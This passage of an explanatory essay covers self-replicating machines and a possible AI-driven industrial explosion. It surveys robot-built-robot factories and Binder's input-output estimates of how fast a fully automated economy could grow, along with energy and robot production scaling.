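- An electric motor needs fine insulated wire and thin sheets of special steel. Most compact, powerful motors also need neodymium magnets, which require a mine, a chemical plant that can separate elements with almost identical properties, and furnaces that work without air.
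- Tools that cut steel have to be harder than steel. Many are made of tungsten carbide, which manufacturers press from powder, bake and then grind with diamond.
- A computer chip takes hundreds of processing steps, which depend on extremely pure silicon, gases and light-sensitive chemicals from specialised suppliers.

Each of these chains needs machines that themselves contain bearings, motors, tools and chips, so even the machine that grinds bearings needs bearings to run. A factory can start with imported parts, so this circular dependence isn't a logical obstacle, but it tends to increase k in the formula above. Measuring closure by mass hides the problem, because a kilogram of steel plate counts as much as a kilogram of chips.

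A small system also needs almost as many kinds of equipment as a large one. A plant that supplies bearings to a thousand factories is far more economical than a thousand miniature plants. In Metzger and colleagues' scheme, likewise, one laboratory makes chips for the whole Moon, so each site doesn't need its own. Many processes also can't shrink indefinitely. The NASA team learned that about a tonne was the smallest practical size for the acid plant that separates metals from lunar soil. The team's design contains two of these plants, at 1.25 tonnes each, so a much smaller seed would have required a different process.

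Designers can replace a difficult part with an easier one, as the NASA team did with its copper-free wires, but the replacement is usually heavier or performs worse. Aluminium wire has to be thicker than copper to carry the same current, and motors without strong magnets are heavier for the same power. The crude alloys in the plan by Metzger and colleagues make the second generation 2.5 times as heavy. If a factory produces the same number of kilograms a day, a copy that weighs 2.5 times as much takes 2.5 times as long to build. Higher closure can therefore slow growth, at least until the industry can make better materials.

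Precision raises a similar difficulty, because errors can accumulate as machine tools make parts for their successors. If errors grew by 10 per cent with each copy, they would be 2.6 times as large after ten generations. Careful work can prevent this decline. Machinists have long known how to make three metal plates flat by scraping them against one another in pairs, without any flatter plate to copy. But the method is slow and requires good measurement, and a self-replicating system would have to include the machines that do this work as well as those that cut the metal.

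### What people have built

The NASA team proposed four phases of demonstration, each harder than the one before. The phases are a useful scale for judging machines that are said to copy themselves.

- In Phase A, a robot assembles a duplicate from finished parts, copies its program into it and switches it on. The duplicate then has to build another.
- In Phase B, it also assembles useful products.
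- In Phase C, people supply only metal bars, ingots and sheets. The system makes all the parts, including those of the machines that make parts.
- In Phase D, it starts from ore and soil.

Laboratory robots have worked at the level of Phase A. Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built the best-known example in 2005 from 10-centimetre cubes, each containing a motor, a microprocessor and electromagnets. A tower of four cubes could bend over, pick up more cubes that people had set out, and stack them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. Lego-based robots at Johns Hopkins University had earlier assembled copies of themselves from a few finished sections. Both kinds of robot copied their own arrangement, as von Neumann's machine does in its reservoir, but made none of their motors or chips.

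This kind of replication is easiest when the robot only has to perform a trivial last step. The NASA team imagined a robot whose only task is to insert a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Once the fuse is in, the second robot works, and the first has in a sense reproduced. How impressive a self-copying robot is therefore depends on how much of the copy was already finished when it began.

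In 2005, the engineer Adrian Bowyer started RepRap, a project at the University of Bath to develop 3D printers that print plastic parts for more printers. In 2008, the first model, Darwin, printed the plastic parts for a working copy. These made up about half of the copy's parts, not counting fasteners. The builder had to buy the motors, circuit boards, steel rods, belts and heated nozzle, as well as the plastic for printing, and then assemble the copy by hand.

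RepRap makes parts from raw plastic but can't assemble them, so it does some of Phase C and none of Phase A. The share of one half overstates its self-sufficiency, because the printed parts are mostly brackets and mounts, while the bought parts handle movement, heating and control. The design still spread widely because the missing parts were cheap and available almost everywhere. A system with low closure can multiply quickly as long as a much larger industry supplies it.

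### Factories where robots build robots

UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, has opened a factory in Liuzhou that can produce 10,000 humanoids a year, according to TechRadar's *China’s UBTech opens world-first factory that builds a humanoid robot* (September 2026). Humanoids and driverless vehicles do part of the work. Two of UBTECH's Cruzr models unload materials, and the factory makes Cruzr robots as well as the Walker S series. This is a small step towards replication, because robots there help produce more of their own kind.

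Metzger quotes an account of an earlier factory of this kind, near Mount Fuji, where the robot maker Fanuc's robots built about 50 other robots every 24 hours, sometimes unsupervised for 30 days at a time. That is about 18,000 a year, well above UBTECH's capacity, although industrial arms and humanoids are very different products. The plant stopped when it ran out of room to store the finished robots. The robots also left by truck instead of building a second plant, and adding more robots to the line wouldn't have raised output without more parts to assemble.

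UBTECH's figure of 10,000 robots a year measures capacity rather than production. *UBTECH leads world in full-size* reports that the company sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for 820 million yuan, or about $109,000 each. It would need to sell more than nine times as many to use the full capacity. The headline also gives a rate of one robot every ten minutes. At that rate, the factory could make 10,000 robots in about 1,670 hours, or 42 weeks of 40 hours, so it would not need to run around the clock. Shenzhen Government Online describes a line in Foshan, built by Leju Robotics and a partner, with a similar capacity but a rate of one robot every 30 minutes. That line would need about 5,000 hours a year, so the two plants' similar capacities assume very different working hours.

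Closure depends more on which steps the robots perform. Unloading materials is the kind of work that Rivière and Denain found robots do best, while connecting cables and fitting small parts are much harder. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that UBTECH wants its Walker robots to reach 80 per cent of human productivity by 2027, and that it still has to solve problems with dexterity, motion control and hands. A robot with those limitations probably doesn't do most of the fine assembly on its own production line. A factory's capacity also doesn't show how many people work there or how often they have to help the machines.

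Many of the parts must arrive finished. The Liuzhou factory covers 14,000 square metres, about the area of two football pitches, which leaves no room for a steelworks, a battery plant, a magnet factory and a chip factory. The factory also relies on outside knowledge. Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH, Siemens forge strategic partnership to scale robot production* (2026) reports that Siemens's industrial software business agreed to help UBTECH reach a capacity of 10,000 robots a year. In the first section's terms, the factory lacks closure in both matter and information.

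The Chinese carmaker XPeng announced in 2025 that it aimed to start mass-producing its own humanoid robot, Iron, by the end of 2026. A carmaker's experience with motors, batteries and assembly lines is useful for this, and it could use the robots in its own plants. Assessing closure would require figures for the work XPeng's robots do on the line, the work people still do, and the parts that come from suppliers, none of which a target date for mass production provides.

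Fully automating a robot assembly line would still leave most of the replication problem unsolved. If final assembly took a tenth of the labour in a robot, counted from the mine onward, and robots did half of that assembly (both numbers are invented), robots would do 5 per cent of the work of making a robot and people would do the other 95 per cent. By the earlier formula, 1/h, output could then grow by only about 5 per cent before labour became scarce again. If robots did all the assembly, the limit would rise to 11 per cent.

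Replication requires more than assembly. Suppose UBTECH kept a full year's output of 10,000 robots and put them to work for the company. If they could only unload materials and do simple assembly, most would have nothing to do, because the factory would receive no more motors or chips than before. To double production, the robots would have to build a second factory and also expand the suppliers, the suppliers' suppliers and the mines.

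Freitas and Gilbreath wrote in 1982 that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy, and nobody has found it since. An industrial explosion on Earth wouldn't need to know the minimum, because it could start with all the existing mines and factories and buy from them the parts its machines couldn't make. It would then have to expand those suppliers too, and its growth would depend on how quickly the slowest of them could copy itself.

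## How fast could today's industry copy itself without workers?

An industry that runs without workers has to expand its suppliers, and their suppliers, along with itself. The economy can put more of its machines into whichever suppliers are holding it back, so the slowest one doesn't alone determine how fast the whole grows. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Coefficient Giving, estimated this growth rate for the United States using input-output tables, the official records of what industries buy from one another. He found that American industry, with robots and computers in place of its workers, could double in about a year if it reinvested everything it made.

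### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy produces only machines and energy. Making one machine a year takes half a machine already in place and 0.1 units of energy. Making one unit of energy a year takes three machines. There are no workers, nothing wears out, and nobody consumes anything.

If energy were free, an output of one machine a year would tie up only half a machine, and the stock of machines could grow at a rate of 1/0.5 = 2 a year. But the 0.1 units of energy tie up another 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 machines in power plants. An output of one machine a year therefore needs 0.8 machines altogether, and the growth rate is

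1/0.8 = 1.25 a year.

The doubling time is 0.69/1.25 years, or about 6.6 months. Counting the machine shops but not the power plants gives 4.1 months, which is too short. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate from US manufacturing also leaves out the power plants.

The economy can grow at 1.25 a year only if five eighths of its machines make machines and three eighths make energy. Any other mix would produce too much of one and too little of the other. The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate an economy can reach with given production methods, if it reinvests everything and has the right mix of industries. It is named after John von Neumann, who designed the self-replicating machine and also worked out how to find this rate for an economy with any number of goods.

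### The calculation for a whole economy

With hundreds of industries, the figures go into three tables, or matrices, each with a row for every good and a column for every industry.

- The input matrix, A, gives the amount of each good that an industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car.
- The capital matrix, B, gives the amount of each good that an industry must own per dollar of yearly output, such as the presses and buildings of a car factory.
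- The depreciation matrix, D, gives the amount of each good that an industry must buy each year to replace what wears out, again per dollar of yearly output.

Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. All of that output has to go somewhere, so

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c + e,

where dx/dt is the rate at which output rises, c is what households consume, and e is exports. The term B(dx/dt) is the new equipment that higher output requires. Binder treats the economy as closed, which makes e zero, and sets c to zero to find the fastest possible growth. If every industry grows at the same rate g, then dx/dt = gx, and the equation becomes

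(I − A − D)x = gBx,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. Dividing through gives

(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x.

The left side is the total output needed to duplicate the whole capital stock once, including what suppliers use up in the process. The right side is each industry's annual output multiplied by the same number of years. Most mixes of industries don't satisfy this equation. Mathematicians call a mix that does an eigenvector and the number that goes with it an eigenvalue. Here the largest eigenvalue is 1/g, and its eigenvector is the mix of industries that can sustain the growth.

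In the two-industry example, D is zero and the other matrices contain these numbers.

| | Machine industry | Energy industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up (A) | 0 | 0 |
| Energy used up (A) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Machines owned (B) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Energy owned (B) | 0 | 0 |

The largest eigenvalue is 0.8, and the mix is ten machines for every unit of energy. Duplicating the capital stock takes 0.8 years of output, so the growth rate is 1/0.8 = 1.25 per year, as before.

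The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and Binder uses the 398 whose products he can match to an industry. He adds government data on about 60 types of equipment and building. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year, and structures 2 to 4 per cent. He also includes the public roads, water systems and power plants that private industry relies on, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Assuming free labour and today's working hours, he calculates a growth rate of 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years.

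An economy growing at its maximum rate would look very different from today's. The table shows its largest industries when Binder includes the cost of robots and computers.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share at the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
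| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Machinery's share would be 16 times what it is now, so the result describes an economy that has already made this shift. In Part 2 of the series, Binder expects the shift to take several years.

### What it costs to replace a worker

The calculation includes robots and computers as two more industries, with their own suppliers and factories. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 in mass production and works around the clock at human speed. It would then do the work of about four full-time employees who each cost $70,000 a year, so replacing each dollar of yearly wages for physical work requires about 10 cents' worth of robot. At $30 an hour, the robot would earn back its price in six weeks.

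Replacing any worker, manual or not, also takes computing power. Binder uses an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that 10^15 operations a second are plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can perform about 30 times as many and costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Since people work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, one server could replace about 130 of them. At $70,000 each, those workers cost $9.1 million a year, so the data centre costs about 5 cents per dollar of yearly wages. Binder puts the payback time at about a week, but his figures imply about 17 days.

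These costs hardly slow growth. At today's working hours, the rate falls from 0.61 to 0.56 a year. If robots cost ten times as much and computing needs were ten times as large, the rate would fall to 0.33 a year, and the doubling time would rise to 2.1 years. Rivière and Denain found present robots to be three to ten times slower than people. The pessimistic case above roughly covers this, because ten robots working at a tenth of a person's speed do the work of one person.

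The estimate for computing is much less certain. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four powers of ten. If it extends equally far above and below Binder's figure, replacing workers could take 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, or $5 of data centre for each dollar of yearly wages. Commenting as djbinder, Binder accepted that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth a lot, though he expects them to fall quickly. He is probably right that they will fall, but nobody will know how much computing a capable robot needs until someone builds one.

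These payback times rely on today's wages, as does Davidson and Hadshar's calculation. The growth rate mostly avoids this problem because it depends on the metal, electronics and factories needed to make the robots, not on the price of their work.

### Working hours and waiting times

Most factories stand idle for much of the week because their workers go home. Robots could keep working, which would raise output without any new equipment. Binder uses a Census Bureau survey of manufacturers to compare four schedules, including "full production", "emergency" and "continuous". "Full production" means full use of the existing shifts. "Emergency" means the most that plants could produce in a national emergency, running day and night with realistic stops for maintenance. "Continuous" means running all 168 hours of the week without stopping, which is a theoretical maximum. Binder expects a robot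 economy to fall between "emergency" and "continuous".

New plants also take time to build. Binder's simple model of such delays, described earlier, gave all capital the same lag, but the full calculation uses separate waits for equipment and buildings. If a good has to be committed τ years before it becomes useful, the calculation multiplies its cost by e^(gτ), where g is the growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, a two-year wait multiplies the cost by five. Faster growth makes waiting more costly, which slows growth, so a computer has to adjust g until both sides of the equation are equal. In the two-industry example, a six-month wait for every machine lowers the growth rate from 1.25 to 0.83 a year.

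Builders install materials throughout construction, with the last going in just before the plant opens, so the average wait is only about half the construction time. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder finds that for the American economy on an emergency schedule, a wait of about five weeks for equipment and six months for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66 a year. If building projects took about four years, for an average wait of two, the rate would still be 0.48, and the economy would double in 1.4 years.

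The next table shows the annual growth rate as Binder adds each element to those above it. The mining row doubles the capital needed for mining and for oil and gas, to allow for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels. The waiting-times row includes waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

| | Current hours | Full production | Emergency | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
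| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Waiting times | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The bottom row is Binder's main result. The economy would double in 1.2 years on an emergency schedule and in 9 months if it ran continuously.

The continuous figure is probably too high. The Census survey doesn't cover mines or building sites, so Binder uses the average working week there, 46 hours in mining and 40 in construction. These are the employees' hours, not the equipment's. Many large mines already run day and night with several crews, so they have much less idle time to use than a 46-hour week suggests. Binder also assumes that a machine wears out at the same rate however heavily it is used. If wear rose in proportion to output, continuous growth would be about 9 percentage points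 lower, but emergency growth only 2.5 points lower.

The fuel allowance is generous too. In Binder's separate estimate for an economy that runs entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage, the emergency rate falls to 0.45 a year before counting any waiting times.

### Other countries and older methods

To see whether American industry is unusual, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using less detailed tables with 45 industries. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, where the capital figures look wrong. Growth rates for the other 16 range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, which means doubling in 1.3 years. The United States also comes out at 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables, so the coarser data seem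 to lower the result slightly.

The agreement between countries is good evidence that an annual doubling isn't peculiar to American statistics. But the estimates could still share an error, such as wrongly assuming that robots can do the work. They also leave out China, the largest manufacturer.

Today's production methods might not be the fastest. Companies chose them when labour was expensive and capital was cheap, but in an automated economy labour would be cheap and capital expensive. Part 3 describes four ways in which existing production could adapt.

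- Factories could do without whatever exists only for people, such as offices, canteens, payroll departments and drivers' cabs.
- Better management could bring average plants closer to the best ones. The plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces roughly 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average, and Binder thinks AI could close about a third of that gap.
- Builders could make cheaper equipment that doesn't last as long. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would see the economy grow a billionfold, so nearly all of its working life would come when it was too small a part of the total to matter.
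- Industries could use more labour and less machinery, because robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage.

The first change is the most certain, since a site without people doesn't need a canteen. The others depend on much less reliable numbers. Binder's limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become are estimates by the AI model Claude, which weren't based on measurements. He estimated how far industries would shift towards labour by extrapolating from studies of small wage changes to a fall of more than 90 per cent.

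He then looked for faster methods in older American tables, which go back to 1947. The growth rate with free labour has more than halved since then. Manufacturers have mostly made progress by replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed per tonne of steel. When labour is almost free, a steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery can be a better investment than one with five workers and a lot of machinery.

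Binder found 97 goods, such as electricity and aluminium, that he could compare across the decades. A computer program chose the cheapest method for each from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. It had to take each method whole, so an aluminium smelter from 1972 had to use 1972 construction and even 1972 law firms. Robots and computers always came from the 2017 economy, since no earlier one could make them. The program chose the oldest methods mainly for heavy industry.

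The table compares the results on an emergency schedule. They assume construction at the fastest demonstrated speeds, with no time spent on permits, and don't account for costlier mining or fuel.

| Methods | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without what only people need | 0.88 | 9 months |
| 2017 methods with all four changes | 1.28 to 1.41 | About 6 months |
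| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without what only people need | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, with the first three changes | 1.69 to 1.84 | 5 months |

Binder bases his estimate of a doubling time of four to eight months, or a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, on these results. The lower half of that range has much better support than the upper half. He measures the most easily compared goods in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, but for many others he has to rely on sales adjusted for inflation, which may hide changes in quality. Some of the capital that industry has added since 1947 controls pollution, and a country might not want to give that up to double a few months sooner. Still, the old tables describe methods that once supplied a whole economy, which is firmer evidence than a forecast of future inventions.

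### Who would buy the output?

In Binder's calculation, factories sell mostly to other factories, so demand doesn't depend on people buying twice as many refrigerators every year. A steelworks sells to a machine builder, which sells to a mine, which sells ore to the steelworks. Demand can keep up with supply as long as the owners want more factories, which they will only if they expect to get something from them eventually.

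Binder argues that today's low rate of reinvestment is a poor guide to how much people would want to reinvest if robots replaced workers. People now consume four fifths of output, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out capital, partly because there would be nobody to work in extra factories. Robots could do that work, so the return on a new factory would be far higher.

To estimate how much people would reinvest, Part 1 uses a standard formula that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey. It describes a single planner who chooses between consuming now and consuming more later. The best growth rate is

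g = (λ − ρ)/η,

where λ is the Von Neumann growth rate, which is also the yearly return on reinvested output. The discount rate ρ measures how much less a year's delay makes consumption worth, partly because people may not survive to enjoy it. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

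Waiting a year to consume earns the planner a return of λ. But the planner discounts later consumption by ρ for the delay, and by a further ηg because people will be richer by then and will value each unit less. At the best rate of growth, the return equals the total discount, so λ = ρ + ηg, and rearranging gives the formula.

Binder's results correspond to values of about 1.5 for η and 0.1 for ρ. On a continuous schedule,

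(0.95 − 0.1)/1.5 ≈ 0.57 a year,

which means a doubling time of about 1.2 years. On an emergency schedule, the growth rate is about 0.32 and the doubling time about 2.2 years. The planner reinvests 60 per cent of output in the first case and 54 per cent in the second, after replacing worn-out equipment.

Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, which would put the emergency doubling time between 1.4 and 2.8 years. Economists measured η in economies where consumption rises by a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether it would stay the same if consumption doubled every two years. The discount rate, ρ, could matter more. If war or some other disaster had a 30 per cent chance each year of destroying everything people had saved, ρ would be at least 0.3, and doubling would take about 3.6 years. If people reinvested only a fifth of what was left after replacement, which is still more than they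 do now, the growth rate would be about 0.12 a year, and doubling would take almost six years.

At first, people would have uses for much more output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about seven years if each doubling takes 2.2 years. Reinvesting more of the output would lower consumption only temporarily. If people cut their consumption from four fifths of output to half, and output then doubled every 20 months, they would be consuming as much as before after about 14 months.

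Once those wants were satisfied, the case for continued growth would depend more on competition. Binder describes two countries that start at the same size and could both grow at 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second, and after ten years it would produce about 55 times as much.

But the country that reinvested half would also be about 55 times as productive as when it started, and could give its people almost anything they wanted. It would have reason to reinvest more only if it feared its rival's power or cared about its rank. Some governments surely would, and because they would grow fastest, they would soon produce most of the world's output. So unless rivals agree to limit reinvestment or stop each other by force, high reinvestment is likely somewhere, though not necessarily everywhere.

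### How far the tables can be trusted

Input-output analysis has a good record when the economy being projected is much like the one measured. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder applies it to an economy very different from the measured one, with 16 times the share of machinery and no workers.

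The calculation assumes that an industry needs the same inputs per unit of output at any size, so a steelworks that makes twice as much steel uses twice as much ore, electricity and equipment. This assumption may make growth look too slow, because firms can switch to cheaper materials and produce more efficiently at larger scale. But the best sites for mines, ports and power plants are already in use, and new sites may need more equipment for the same output. Binder allows for this only in mining.

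Although the tables record dollars and an industrial explosion would transform prices, a change in the price of a uniform product wouldn't affect the calculated growth rate. If the price of steel doubled, each tonne would count as twice as many dollars both where the steelworks sold it and where others used it. Dollar figures are less reliable when one industry sells very different products. A dollar spent on simple bearings for conveyor belts may represent much less equipment than a dollar spent on precision bearings for machine tools, but both count the same in the table. This matters because a growing economy would need a different mix of products from the one the table averages.

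Industry averages hide how much equipment chip factories need. The data on capital cover only about 70 broad industries, and each of the 398 smaller ones is given the figure for its group. The calculation therefore assumes that chip factories, which are some of the most expensive ever built, need no more equipment per dollar of output than the rest of the electronics industry. It also assumes a closed economy, so it treats imported equipment as if American industry could make it in the same way as its other machinery. This includes the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

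Commenting as djbinder, Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital needed, and that industry could compensate for long delays by building more chip factories. If chip factories account for 1 per cent of all capital and each dollar spent on them takes three years to become productive, then at a growth rate of 0.6 a year the multiplier e^(gτ) is about six. Chip factories would then take up about 6 per cent of the total. That is tolerable, but the industry would need to have started building three years earlier for six times the demand that existed then.

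The reply works for a delay, but not for a component whose output can't be expanded at will, perhaps because one company has the know-how and takes years to pass it on. If every machine needs such a component and its supply can double only every three years, the number of machines can't double any faster, even if the component costs a dollar. Binder said he was sceptical of a chip bottleneck but hadn't investigated it in detail, and that it might be hidden inside a larger industry. A separate row for advanced chips, with its own figures for equipment and suppliers, would be the most useful addition to his model.

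All of this assumes that machines already do every job. Jones and Tonetti's work shows how much that assumption matters. They calculated that if American private business had automated no further tasks after 1950, while the machines it already used kept improving at their historical rate, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

If robots can do all but 3 per cent of the labour, an economy on Binder's emergency schedule would take about six years to reach the 33-fold limit worked out earlier. If all manual work still needs people, it would reach its threefold limit in less than two years. These two cases differ far more than any two columns in Binder's tables.

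Binder concludes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which "is a claim about technology rather than economics". The calculation mostly supports this. Even with six-month waits, costlier mining and only a fifth of net output reinvested, a fully automated American economy would grow at about 12 per cent a year, several times faster than it does now. But getting from 12 per cent to doubling every year depends on how much the owners choose to reinvest, which can't be determined from a table of production methods. Neither can the chance that robots will learn the work, and Binder's calculation assumes that they will.

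## How long would the first doublings take?

Binder's annual doubling applies to an economy that has already shifted towards machinery, metals and construction. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long that shift would take. In its estimate, energy production would first double in about four years, and double again about two years later.

### Growing from a small start

Binder begins with a simple model in which investors put part of the economy's output each year into a separate industry run by robots. That industry reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows according to

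dK/dt = λK + fY,

where λ is the Von Neumann growth rate, Y is the output of the ordinary economy, which stays constant, and f is the share of it that investors contribute. Total output has doubled when the robot industry produces as much as the ordinary economy. If each dollar of yearly output requires κ dollars of capital, this takes

T = ln(1 + λκ/f)/λ years.

Americans spend about 13 per cent of output on new buildings, equipment and housing. Binder calculates that if all of that went to the robot industry, total output would double in about five years. If the industry got 0.1 per cent of output instead, doubling would take about twelve years. The difference is only about seven years because an industry that gets 130 times less investment is about seven doublings behind (2^7 is 128), and each doubling takes about a year.

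A small group of determined investors could therefore start an industrial explosion without much help from anyone else. But the model assumes that they can buy suitable machines immediately, no matter how few the economy makes.

### Why energy takes about four years

Binder's fuller model removes that assumption. It divides the American economy into 71 industries, each of which can produce only as much as its existing equipment allows. A planner decides how hard to run each industry and where to add capacity, while consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels. The planner's final production goal makes little difference. According to the turnpike theorem, the fastest way to reach almost any distant goal is to first build up the industries that make capital goods and switch to the goal near the end, just as the fastest route for a long drive usually includes a motorway.

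In the model, machinery and primary metals double within months, because the economy now makes so little of them and can redirect resources from elsewhere. Construction takes longer, and utilities, Binder's proxy for energy production, take longest. Energy is already a large part of the economy, so doubling it requires a lot of new equipment. Energy production also needs an unusual amount of capital, about $7.60 per dollar of yearly output according to Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry uses it.

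The table shows the results for an economy that runs day and night on the emergency schedule. The wait is the average time between paying for new capital and being able to use it.

| Limit on reinvestment | Average wait | First doubling of energy | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.4 years | 1.4 years more |
| None | 6 months | 4.1 years | 1.9 years more |
| 50% of output | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years more |
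| 30% of output | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years more |
| 30% of output | 12 months | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years more |

Even in the top row, which assumes every new power plant works as soon as someone pays for it, energy production can't double within two years. With a realistic delay between payment and operation, the minimum doubling time rises to about four years.

The second doubling is faster because the industries that build power plants have grown in the meantime. Suppose that builders could at first add 5 per cent of today's generating capacity a year, and that their output doubled every year (both numbers are invented). They would need 3.9 years to double the total capacity. The next doubling requires twice as many new plants but would take only 1.5 years, because by then the builders would be working 15 times as fast as they did at first. The third would take 1.2 years,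 close to the one year in which the builders' output doubles.

Limiting reinvestment to half of output hardly delays the first doubling, and Binder finds that reinvesting more than about 70 per cent gives no further benefit. When people eat out less, they free up money, but this doesn't increase factories' capacity to make turbines. Dismantling the existing capital stock doesn't help much either. Americans own about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but most of the surplus is in housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which people still use and which contain little that would help to build a factory. Even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of the materials, they would save at most a few months.

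Working hours matter much more. At today's hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even without a wait for construction. If that wait added as much time as it does on the emergency schedule, the total would be about six years. The four-year estimate therefore depends on robots being able to run mines, factories and building sites through the night almost from the start.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* notes two simplifications that work in opposite directions. It assumes a mature automated economy from the first day, but investors would take time to react and builders would have to learn new methods. It also starts from the present economy, which will probably have moved some way towards automation and capital goods before AI can do every job.

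A planner coordinates better than a market would. In his August 2026 article, Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers at first, so prices of physical goods would rise before falling. Factories might employ more people for a while.

The model probably underestimates the delay from specialised equipment. Customers now wait years for a large power transformer, although a factory needs only about three months to make one, according to Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Part 3 includes those three months but leaves out the time spent in the queue. That is reasonable once transformer factories have long been growing along with the rest of the economy, but in the first few years everyone would be ordering at once. Part 2 does limit each industry to its existing capacity, but it divides the economy into only 71 industries and puts transformers and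 household appliances in the same one. It therefore counts a washing-machine factory as capacity for making transformers, even though the factory would need a thorough refit first.

### How many robots could factories make?

In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Making them is not a major constraint, because robots are a small part of the capital the economy needs. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine in more detail how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that ordinary engineers and factory workers expand production, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so their estimates apply to the start-up period.

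Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production had been doubling every six months. If that continued, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. They don't trust this projection, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity rather than for work.

They look instead at how much faster production of other goods grew after a sudden rise in demand, mostly in wartime. In the next table, a figure of 2 in the middle columns means that production doubled each year. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

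| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| Drones flown by video link, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
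| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

Denain and Rivière take a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable. The range excludes rubber, the highest case, and drones, the lowest. They multiply the present yearly growth of each type of robot by these figures. Production of four-legged robots, for example, doubles every ten months, or grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives a factor of 3.2 to 5.1, which means doubling every five to seven months. (They give five to eight.) For humanoids, they suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 a year. Three years of faster growth would bring production to between 10 million and 30 million a year.

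These precedents may be too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. Wartime governments could order whole industries to convert, which makes their record hard to match. But a machine that could replace manual workers would have a much larger market than any weapon. Even synthetic rubber, which grew fastest of the six, took the United States four years and government funding to build into an industry from almost nothing.

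Denain and Rivière then check whether enough factories and parts would be available. They think new robot factories in China would take six to nine months if funding were unlimited, compared with ten to twelve months normally. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. They think most Western countries would need two years or more. Converting a Western car plant takes less time, and Ford needed eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles. Production therefore can't rise much above its current trend in the first year.

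One estimate of how many factories the world would need is based on RoboFab, Agility Robotics' plant, which has 70,000 square feet of floor and a target of 10,000 robots a year. If it met 60 per cent of that target, it would make 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

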